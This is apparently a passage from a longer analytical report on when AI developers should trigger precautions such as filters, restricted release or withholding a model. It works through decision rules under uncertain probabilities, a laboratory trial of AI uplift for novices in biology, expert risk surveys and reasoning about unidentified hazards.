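### Why each measure needs its own trigger

Withholding a model and adding a filter for questions about pathogens need different cutoffs because mistakes in each case lose different amounts of value. Suppose the filter reduces the value of a harmless model from +10 to +9 and stops 90 percent of the damage from a harmful one, changing its value from −1,000 to −100. A false alarm then loses 1 unit of value, and a miss loses 900. At d′ = 2 and with a 5 percent prior, the cutoff is −0.93 for the filter and 0.17 for withholding the model. At the filter's cutoff, 82 percent of harmless models would get the filter. Adding it is justified when the probability of harm is at least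 about 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for withholding the model.

For this reason, Kaivanto thinks it is meaningless to ask when precaution is warranted without naming the precaution. Much of the literature on the precautionary principle doesn't specify the measure, and a rule that doesn't specify one can't have a correct threshold. He also requires a new calculation for any combination of measures, because the cost of two measures together may differ from the sum of their separate costs.

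A measure can also create its own hazards. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which proved toxic in laboratory animals or warmed the climate. Such side effects occur whether or not the original hazard is real, so they make a false alarm more harmful and reduce the advantage of a correct alarm over a miss. Both changes raise the cutoff.

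### The 5 percent convention and the argument from inductive risk

People who want to wait for evidence often have in mind the standard used in many sciences. Researchers report an effect only if the data would be unlikely without it, and they keep the false alarm rate to 5 percent or less. In the example, this standard sets the cutoff at 1.64 for every test, however much harm a false alarm or a missed hazard would do.

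| d′ | Harmful models missed under the 5% convention | Cost of errors under the 5% convention | Cost of errors with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | about 1,850 | about 580 |
| 1 | 74% | about 3,750 | about 910 |
| 0.2 | 93% | about 4,680 | 950 |

At d′ = 1, a company that released every model unless the test found significant evidence of harm would incur about four times the loss of a company that held back every model without testing. Weaker tests let more models pass because they rarely find significant evidence of harm. A lack of significant evidence is therefore a poor reason to release a model unless it comes with an estimate of how often the test would detect harm that is present.

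The 5 percent line has no deep justification. The statistician Ronald Fisher called it "convenient" in 1925, and the tables in his books listed only selected values. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the rival theory of hypothesis testing, said researchers should weigh the consequences of both kinds of error, but they gave no formula for doing so and in practice also endorsed the 5 percent level.

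Philosophers call the case against a fixed evidence threshold the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner made it in 1953, and Heather Douglas later developed it. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one risks being wrong. How much evidence they should require depends on how bad the error would be, including its practical and moral consequences. Kaivanto's formula expresses the required amount of evidence as a number.

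Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should make the adjustment themselves. Kaivanto describes a way to avoid the problem, in which scientists report a probability and policymakers combine it with their own view of the costs. He thinks nobody would need a precautionary principle if everyone worked this way. But many scientists report only whether a result passed the 5 percent threshold, and the principle works as a "patch" for the mismatch between what they report and what policymakers need. Kaivanto and Kwon had already argued in *The precautionary principle as a heuristic patch* (2015) that a threshold that doesn't vary with costs is unsuitable for policy.

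### How well a real test discriminates

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available direct test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Of the participants, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

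The main outcome was the number of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

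The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, which would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

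If the false alarm rate is 5 percent, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 2.9 for the planned trial. The actual trial had a d′ of about 1.3 for a doubling of the odds and 2.3 for a tripling. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers' method for such small counts tends to give false alarms less than 5 percent of the time.

The counts can also be applied to the worked example, where a company could release a model only on evidence at least 5.3 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a harmful one. Given nine successes in total, a split of four to five is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles a novice's odds, and about 6 times as likely as if it triples them. If a harmful model is one that triples the odds, the trial reduces the probability of harm from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent, just enough for release. If doubling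 the odds is already harmful, the probability falls only to about 2.2 percent, and the company should still hold the model back. The decision would therefore depend on how the company defined the hazard, even after a year's work on a trial that found no sign of help with the main outcome.

More sensitive measures suggested that AI may have helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, which narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level (P = 0.059). When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Counting steps can raise d′ because it uses information from people who failed to finish, but completing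 half the steps does not produce a virus.

Tests on a computer show much larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity tasks that involved no laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored 22 percent on a set of difficult virology questions, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. A company would need to know how closely written scores track success in the laboratory before treating any of these tests as having a high d′ for biological attacks.

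The trial's result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. It finds that only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of DNA fragments and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so as many as 41 percent of those with a workable plan may have managed the practical part. A lack of practical skill had seemed to be the main obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. The paper also finds that the chatbots often gave bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find a larger effect, but no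 such laboratory trial seems to have been published.

Trials like this are slow. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, wrote for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that this one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release, and building safeguards before any trial shows they are needed. He accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk between trials if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten safeguards after release. The argument doesn't apply to releases the company can't reverse.

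### What if the prior and the costs decide everything?

Nobody has measured the prior probability that an advanced AI model is harmful, or how much harm a miss would do. If the test is weak, critics can fairly say that the formula only returns the assumptions put into it. For example, with a d′ of 0.2 and a prior of 5 percent, the trigger always fires. Lowering the prior to 0.5 percent raises the cutoff from −8.2 to 3.5, and the trigger almost never fires, even for harmful models.

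Kaivanto accepts much of this. He says interest groups would contest every number in a real application, and the formula predicts that their positions would be far apart. For people who don't trust the science, d′ is effectively zero, so only their view of the costs matters. Some of them will want to remove every restriction on AI, and others will want to shut it down.

People's estimates vary enormously. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. They asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.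 This is not the prior for any one AI model, but those priors are probably not much easier to agree on.

The survey also gives some reason to think that evidence can narrow the gap. The forecasters had expected AI to help far more than it did in the trial. Their median predictions were 27 percent success with AI and 12 percent without. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only to 0.2 percent, which seems reasonable after a trial with so few successes. The range of answers narrowed noticeably, but Parry and colleagues had also shown people each other's forecasts, which may explain part of the change.

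Every cutoff implies some combination of a prior and a judgment of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states either one. Someone who uses the 5 percent convention with a test at d′ = 2, and believes that 5 percent of models are harmful, is acting as if a miss were only about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. If that ratio seems far too low for a biological attack, the cutoff is wrong, even if nobody can say whether the right ratio is 100 or 1,000.

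Two problems remain. First, d′ is hard to measure. A doctor can check a blood test on patients known to have the disease, but no developer has a collection of AI models known to have made biological attacks possible. Hong and colleagues had to assume the size of an effect to estimate their chance of detecting it. Second, Kaivanto doesn't think his framework covers general-purpose AI models, since nobody can list all their uses and therefore all the consequences of a wrong decision. That is a serious objection to calculating a single trigger for withholding a model. It is a weaker objection to calculating one for a filter that blocks help with one identified hazard, because the filter affects fewer uses and the company has a better chance of listing them.

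A better test makes the disagreement about priors matter less. Dividing the prior odds of harm by k raises the cutoff by ln(k)/d′, so doubling d′ halves the gap between the cutoffs of two groups with different priors. One group of the advisers discussed earlier put the probability of H at 1 in 20, and the other put it at 1 in 10,000. At d′ = 2 their cutoffs are 0.17 and 3.3. A typical harmful model scores 2, so the first group would hold it back and the second would release it. At d′ = 4 the cutoffs are about 1.6 and 3.2. A typical harmful model now scores 4, above both cutoffs, and a typical harmless one scores 0, below both. The two groups would agree on most models without settling their dispute. If no test that good exists, the company needs a rule that can work with the whole range of probabilities.

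## Setting a trigger when experts cannot agree on a probability

Suppose the company's two groups of advisers have argued about hazard H, help with a biological attack, and the company can wait no longer. The optimists have raised their estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the pessimists are still at 1 in 20, and neither group will move further. The company can say only that the probability of harm, p, is between 0.1 and 5 percent.

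One option is to average the two figures and go back to expected utility, but the decision would then depend on the choice of average. The ordinary average is 2.55 percent. The geometric mean, which people often use for estimates that differ by large factors, is 0.7 percent. Only the ordinary average is above the earlier threshold of about 1 percent.

Several decision rules use the range itself instead. They are easier to compare if the company has a third option, a restricted release to vetted customers. With slightly rounder numbers than before, the expected utilities are

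EU(full release) = 10 − 1,000p

EU(restricted release) = 6 − 200p

EU(hold back) = 0

If the company knew p, it would release the model fully below 0.5 percent, restrict it between 0.5 and 3 percent, and hold it back above 3 percent. All three lines are straight, so each option's best and worst results are at opposite ends of the range.

| | Expected utility if p = 0.1% | Expected utility if p = 5% |
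|---|---|---|
| Full release | 9 | −40 |
| Restricted release | 5.8 | −4 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B has black and red balls too, but you aren't told how many of each. You pick an urn and a color, and you win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. People typically don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain these preferences. Preferring urn A when betting on black implies that black has a probability below one half in urn B, and preferring it when betting on red implies the same about red, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

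Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by the worst. If you think urn B could have anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either color might have only a 30 percent chance of winning, compared with 50 percent for urn A. In general, if C is the set of probabilities, the value of an act is

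V(act) = the lowest EU(act) for any p in C

and the rule is to choose the act with the highest V.

Maxmin expected utility is easily confused with maximin, which ignores probabilities and would have the company hold the model back if there were any possibility of harm. Under maxmin expected utility, a harm that is very improbable throughout the range has little influence on the decision. In this example, both rules hold the model back if the upper end of the range is above 3 percent. Below that, maxmin expected utility allows at least a restricted release.

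Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the rule follows from a list of conditions on a person's preferences. Most of these also appear in expected utility theory, but two are different. The standard independence condition requires someone who prefers f to g to still prefer it after both are mixed with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same value in every state. They also add "uncertainty aversion", which means that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, if you toss a fair coin to choose which color to bet on in urn B, you have a 50 percent chance of winning however many black balls the urn contains. You might prefer this hedge to betting on either color, but the standard independence condition rules that out when the two bets are equally good.

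The theorem derives the set C from preferences. It shows that people who meet its conditions choose as if they had some set of probabilities in mind, but it doesn't show that 0.1 to 5 percent is the right set for the company. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow an interpretation in which C contains the probability distributions that could be true in a statistical problem. The company needs something like this second interpretation, and it has to get C from its advisers.

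The worst expected utilities in the example are −40, −4 and 0, so the company holds the model back. The company should restrict the release if the upper end of the range is above 0.5 percent and hold the model back if it is above 3 percent. Because the trigger depends only on the upper end, it is very sensitive to the most worried adviser's estimate. If all but one of the pessimists lowered their estimates to 0.1 percent, the company would still have to hold the model back.

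### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker chooses a pessimism weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each act the value

α × (its worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its best expected utility)

When α is 1, this rule is maxmin expected utility. In the example, full release scores 9 − 49α, restricted release scores 5.8 − 9.8α, and holding back scores 0. The company therefore releases the model fully if α is below about 0.08, restricts it if α is between about 0.08 and 0.59, and holds it back if α is higher.

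These numbers are less independent of p than they look. In this example, using the weight α gives the same result as believing that

p = 0.1% + α × 4.9%

An α of 0.08 corresponds to a p of 0.5 percent and an α of 0.59 to 3 percent, the same bars as before, so the advisers could continue their argument about p as an argument about α. The Hurwicz rule is still useful if the company's board fixes α in advance for every hazard, because α then reflects how cautious the company wants to be and the advisers can't adjust it for one model. But there is no generally accepted way to choose α.

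The match with a single probability disappears if the options do badly at different ends of the range. Suppose the company could instead pay for a vaccine programme, which is worth −30 if p is 0.1 percent, because the money is mostly wasted, and +10 if p is 5 percent. A company with an α of 0.9 values the programme at −26, so it holds the model back and does not fund the programme. A company that believed p was 4.5 percent, the estimate that corresponds to an α of 0.9, would value the programme at about +6 and pay for it. The pessimistic company rejects a defense against the hazard it is worried about because it imagines a different worst case for each option. Maxmin expected utility has the same feature.

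### Minimax regret

Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, the company picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is the best expected utility available at that probability minus the option's own expected utility.

| | Regret if p = 0.1% | Regret if p = 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Restricted release | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
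| Hold back | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Under this rule, the company restricts the release. With the lower end of the range at 0.1 percent, it restricts the release once the upper end passes 0.9 percent and holds the model back once the upper end passes 7.5 percent. These thresholds are higher than under maxmin because lost benefits also count as regret.

Supporters of precaution disagree about whether this is an advantage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. People can add iron acetate, which will harm the animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions: the iron acetate will save the lake, the lake will recover anyway, or the lake will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

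| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The largest regret is 5 for adding the iron acetate and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favors treating the lake. Maximin favors leaving it alone, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case and prefers maximin. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. They add that minimax regret can support a measure that might not work, if the damage from not trying it would be large enough. Many people would probably call treating the lake the precautionary choice, which suggests that they mean more by precaution than avoiding the worst case.

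One drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the others. If the vaccine programme is added to the list, the best available result at 5 percent becomes +10 instead of 0, so the largest regret rises to 50 for full release, 14 for restricted release and 10 for holding back. The programme has a regret of 39, so the company won't choose it, but adding it means the company should now hold the model back instead of restricting it. A regulator who used minimax regret would have to fix the list of options before anyone calculated the regrets, or lobbyists could change the answer by proposing things nobody intends to do.

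### Robust satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In robust satisficing, the company sets the lowest expected utility it would accept and picks the option that meets this minimum over the largest part of the range of probabilities.

| Minimum the company would accept | Full release meets it | Restricted release meets it | Holding back meets it | Choice |
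|---|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | up to 0.3% | nowhere | nowhere | Full release |
| +1 | up to 0.9% | up to 2.5% | nowhere | Restricted release |
| 0 | up to 1% | up to 3% | everywhere | Hold back |
| −5 | up to 1.5% | everywhere | everywhere | Tie |

When options tie, the company needs another rule, such as choosing the one with more to gain, which here is the restricted release. The choice is very sensitive to the minimum. A company that would accept a small expected loss chooses the restricted release, one that insists on breaking even holds the model back, and one that insists on a profit of 1 also chooses the restricted release.

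The approach has a practical advantage over the other three. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, developed a related method called robust decision-making. They simulate a proposed policy under many different assumptions to find the conditions under which it fails. The parties can then argue about whether those conditions are realistic, which is often easier than agreeing on a probability. Applied to the release, this would produce a statement that both the optimists and the pessimists could accept, such as "restricted release loses more than 5 if p is above 5.5 percent".

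The four rules give the following triggers when the lower end of the range is 0.1 percent. For robust satisficing, the minimum is −5 and the company breaks ties by choosing the option with more to gain.

| Rule | Restrict if the upper end exceeds | Hold back if the upper end exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.5% | 3% |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| Minimax regret | 0.9% | 7.5% |
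| Robust satisficing | 1.5% | 5.5% |

At an upper end of 5 percent, the company would hold the model back under maxmin and restrict it under the other three.

### Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case

Defenders of worst-case reasoning don't recommend it for every decision. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when maximin is a reasonable form of precaution, using conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four of them:

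- Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or what knowledge there is is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. He also thinks the conditions make sense of the debate about climate change, in which people mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold rather than about what to do if they hold.

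Advanced AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities, at least for the largest catastrophes. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents its latest survey, from December 2024. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general version of this question was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The average of the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question was 18.2 percent. About half of the researchers (51 percent) gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and about a quarter (26 percent) gave at least 25 percent.

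In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Only about a tenth of the people contacted for the latest round replied, and Portfolio reports that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. A newer but far smaller poll gave similar results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and more than four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

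Some experts don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of one before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group said there was too little knowledge to make an estimate. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

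The company can't use any of these figures for p, because they cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe. H is one hazard of one model, and the company can test for it. Gardiner's condition about probabilities therefore fits a decision about whether to build much more powerful AI better than it fits a decision about H.

The condition that decision-makers care little about gains above the status quo is harder to meet. Many researchers who worry about AI also think it could be enormously beneficial. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 59 percent of "net pessimists" gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes. Someone who thinks AI might cure most diseases cares about such gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently, as requiring that some outcomes be so bad that no gain could compensate for them. Extinction might qualify,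 but anyone who takes this view has to reject the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

The condition also assumes that holding back guarantees a minimum outcome. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the company can't guarantee the public's safety from H by withholding its own. A regulator who can stop all the developers comes closer to guaranteeing that minimum. The length of the measure also matters, because a three-month delay postpones most of the benefits but loses few of them. The case for worst-case reasoning is therefore stronger for a short delay that applies to everyone than for a permanent ban or a delay by one company.

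Gardiner's third condition requires every option that maximin rejects, including the restricted release, to have an unacceptable possible outcome. A successful biological attack is clearly unacceptable, but if vetting and filters made an attack through the model practically impossible, the restricted release would not meet this condition, and the company would have no reason to go as far as holding the model back. The guaranteed minimum from holding it back must also be acceptable, and someone who expects the model to help stop a pandemic might reasonably say that it isn't.

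Many experts think serious harm from AI is likely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. These thresholds are far below extinction, so the figures don't show that extinction is a realistic threat.

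There is also some tension between the first and last conditions. If "realistic" means "above some minimum probability", the decision-maker needs the number that is supposed to be missing. The philosopher David Resnik tries to avoid this by separating plausibility from probability. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based on grounds such as precedent, analogy and how well the threat fits with what we already know. By that standard H is plausible, because the company can describe the steps of an attack and say which ones a model might help with. "The model might end civilization somehow" has much less support of this kind.

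### Does the width of the range decide the result?

Critics can object that these rules only replace the need for advisers to agree on p with the need to agree on its range. A small change to the range can change the result. The table keeps the lower end at 0.1 percent and varies the upper end.

| Range for p | Maxmin | Hurwicz with α = 0.5 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.4% | Release fully | Release fully | Release fully |
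| 0.1% to 1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0.1% to 5% | Hold back | Restrict | Restrict |
| 0.1% to 10% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The upper end of the range matters more than the choice of rule. In three of the four rows, all three rules lead to the same decision. If the company took its range from the most extreme survey answers, 0 to 100 percent, it would hold back under all three. The Hurwicz rule would give a different result only if α were below 0.03.

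A company could also get the range it wants by choosing whom to ask. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event on existential risk from AI. They answered a slightly altered version of a question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording and date were different, so the two medians aren't directly comparable. But a company that consulted such an audience would get a very different range from one that consulted AI researchers.

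One reply is that a single probability has the same problem and also hides disagreement. A company that announces "p is 0.7 percent" has made a judgment that settles the result, and nobody can see how far apart its advisers were. This is a fair reason to report a range, which at least records the disagreement, but the company still needs a way to decide where the range should end.

The company often doesn't need an exact range. If the lower end is 0.1 percent, minimax regret leads to a restricted release for any upper end between 0.9 and 7.5 percent. The decision is therefore the same whether advisers put the upper end at 3 or 6 percent. The exact figure matters only if it is near 0.9 or 7.5 percent.

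For those cases, it can decide how to form the range before it knows anything about the model. For example, it might name a panel of 20 specialists, ask each for an estimate, and drop the two highest and two lowest. Then no one person could set off the trigger or prevent it from firing. How many estimates to drop is still a judgment, and dropping them could exclude the only specialist who had noticed something important. But the most serious form of the objection is that someone could choose the number to get a particular result for a particular model, and deciding it in advance prevents that.

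### What if nobody can say which side of the threshold a system is on?

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) raises a deeper objection, which concerns harm to AI systems themselves. If an AI system is sentient, meaning it has experiences that feel good or bad, treating it carelessly could be a serious wrong. If it isn't, protecting it wastes resources that could have helped people or animals. A common proposal is to take precautions that require few resources once the probability of sentience is above a threshold. Jonathan Birch, for example, suggests acting when the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore".

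McClelland objects that any estimate of this probability has a large margin of error. Experts disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign should have, and whether the signs used for animals are evidence of consciousness in a machine. If the margin of error includes the threshold, nobody can confidently say whether the precautions apply. He doesn't expect better measurements to help, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation.

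The rules for ranges partly solve this problem. A company that uses maxmin expected utility doesn't have to know which side of the bar a system is on. It uses the upper end of the range, so the trigger fires if the range extends above the bar.

Some philosophers propose that developers should avoid creating any AI system whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland replies that people don't agree on which systems those are. Some are confident that today's language models aren't conscious, and others think the question is open. People could disagree about the upper end of a range in the same way. An adviser who is sure that p is below 0.1 percent may think 5 percent is too unreasonable to include in the range.

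His solution is to look for a testable condition that the harm requires. He says sharks have only one type of color-detecting cell and can't tell colors apart, so we know they don't experience color even if we don't know whether they are conscious. Similarly, a system can't be sentient unless it has valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. If researchers can show that a system has no such states, they can conclude that it needs no protection without settling whether it is conscious.

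This works well for H. Whether a model will contribute to an attack depends partly on how many people want to carry one out, which is very hard to estimate, and partly on whether the model can give correct help with the difficult steps. If good tests show that it can't, p is low even if the pessimists are right about the number of would-be attackers. H is also an easier case than consciousness, because a laboratory trial can measure how much the model helps.

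The method is much better at ruling out a hazard than at showing that one exists. McClelland accepts that if a system does have valenced states, the question of whether it is conscious returns, along with the problem with the threshold. He therefore prefers a stricter rule against building systems with valenced states at all. He admits that this rule could have serious drawbacks if advanced AI turns out to need such states, but he thinks critics have to show that it does.

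The matching rule for H would restrict every model that can help with the difficult steps, without estimating how likely an attack is. Companies that act because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability do something similar. The rule avoids the dispute about p, but the company can no longer weigh the drawbacks of a restriction against the probability of harm. If most new models can help with those steps, the company will restrict most new models, including many that nobody would have misused.

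## Deciding when some hazards may be unidentified

Maxmin expected utility, minimax regret and the other rules for disputed probabilities can't help a company with a hazard that nobody has described. In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose taking precautions when experience suggests that decisions of a certain kind tend to bring bad surprises. This trigger requires neither a description of the hazard nor a probability.

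### Learning from past surprises

A person can't name the possibilities missing from her list, so it isn't obvious how she could have a reason to think the list is incomplete. In a companion paper, *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), Grant and Quiggin prove that she can't deduce that it is. They define belief so that a person believes a statement if it is true in every course of events she considers possible. She built those courses of events from her own list, so none of them contains anything she is unaware of. She therefore believes that she has overlooked nothing, even if she has been wrong about this many times before.

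Experience gives her a different kind of reason to believe that some hazards are unidentified. On Grant and Quiggin's definition, induction from the past supports a statement if she believes it was true at some earlier time and doesn't believe it was ever false. Suppose a company discovers a new kind of hazard in a model it released last year. It now knows that last year's list of hazards was incomplete, and it doesn't know that any earlier list was complete. Induction therefore supports the statement "there are hazards we haven't thought of". Grant and Quiggin point to a similar argument from critics of scientific realism, who say that many successful theories later turned out to be false, so a current theory's success is no evidence that it is true.

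Gaps in other people's lists of hazards can also suggest that one's own list is incomplete. In an example from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, the owner of a firm can sell it for its current value. A lawsuit might lower that value, and a business opportunity might raise it. Only the owner has thought of the lawsuit, and only the buyer has thought of the opportunity. Each thinks the sale can only help them, so they trade, even though one's gain is the other's loss. Each also assumes that the other has missed something. If either had inferred that they might have missed something too, they could have refused. A company that finds serious hazards missing from a competitor's list has the same reason to doubt its own.

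A single surprise is enough to satisfy the definition, and a long run of uneventful releases can't count as evidence the other way, because nobody can establish that a past list was complete. Everyone has been surprised at some point, so a trigger that relied on the definition alone would always fire. Grant and Quiggin admit that such reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme. They add a "small world" principle, which allows a person to treat her list as complete if the rest of the decision is simple enough. For example, if she has noticed that she has always foreseen everything that mattered within the next three moves, she can use expected utility for a decision that will be over in three moves.

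This makes the trigger usable, but Grant and Quiggin don't say how to measure complexity in practice or where to set the limit. Changing the wording of a chatbot's refusals is probably simple enough, and releasing a model with new abilities probably isn't. For decisions between these two, a company would have to rely on its record with similar decisions. In the paper on precaution, Grant and Quiggin assume that the decision-maker has such a record, and that some of her past decisions turned out badly for reasons she hadn't considered.

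### A release with a hazard missing from the table

Their main example is a game against nature, a decision problem in which chance makes all the other moves. They use letters instead of numbers, so the numbers here are invented and separate from the earlier ones for hazard H.

A company can release a new model, which brings a benefit of 10, or hold it back, which is worth 0. It knows the model might help with fraud and do damage of 20. It doesn't know that some models have a further, unlisted hazard, which would make the damage 400 instead of 20. This model has a 30 percent chance of being one of them. The chance of damage is 10 percent whether or not the model has the unlisted hazard. Before deciding, the company can pay 1 for a study that reveals whether the model has the unlisted hazard, but not whether damage will occur.

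| | Ordinary model (70%) | Model with the unlisted hazard (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 | 10 − 0.1 × 400 = −30 | −3.4 |
| Hold back without a study | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then release only if the model is ordinary | 8 − 1 = 7 | −1 | 4.6 |

The company's table has only the column for ordinary models. In that column, releasing the model without a study is worth 8, studying first is worth 7 and holding back is worth 0. The study looks like a waste of money, because it can't reveal anything the company considers possible. A naive company, which maximises expected utility over only the possibilities it has listed, therefore skips the study and releases the model. It expects 8 but gets −3.4 on average. If the model has the unlisted hazard, the company finds out only when the damage occurs.

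An observer who could see both columns would never release the model without a study. The study would let the observer release the 70 percent of models that are ordinary and gain 8 from each. The information is therefore worth 5.6, while the study reduces the payoff by only 1.

### Why the constraint comes before expected utility

Suppose the company remembers past surprises and suspects that its table is missing a column, but can't fill the column in. Grant and Quiggin don't think it can justify the study by calculation. On the company's own list, maximising expected utility always does at least as well as any other rule, so every precaution against unlisted hazards looks like a loss. The company can infer by induction that surprises happen, but this doesn't give it a probability or an amount of damage to put in the table. It therefore has to apply caution before the calculation, first removing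 some options because of its experience with similar decisions and then maximising expected utility among the rest.

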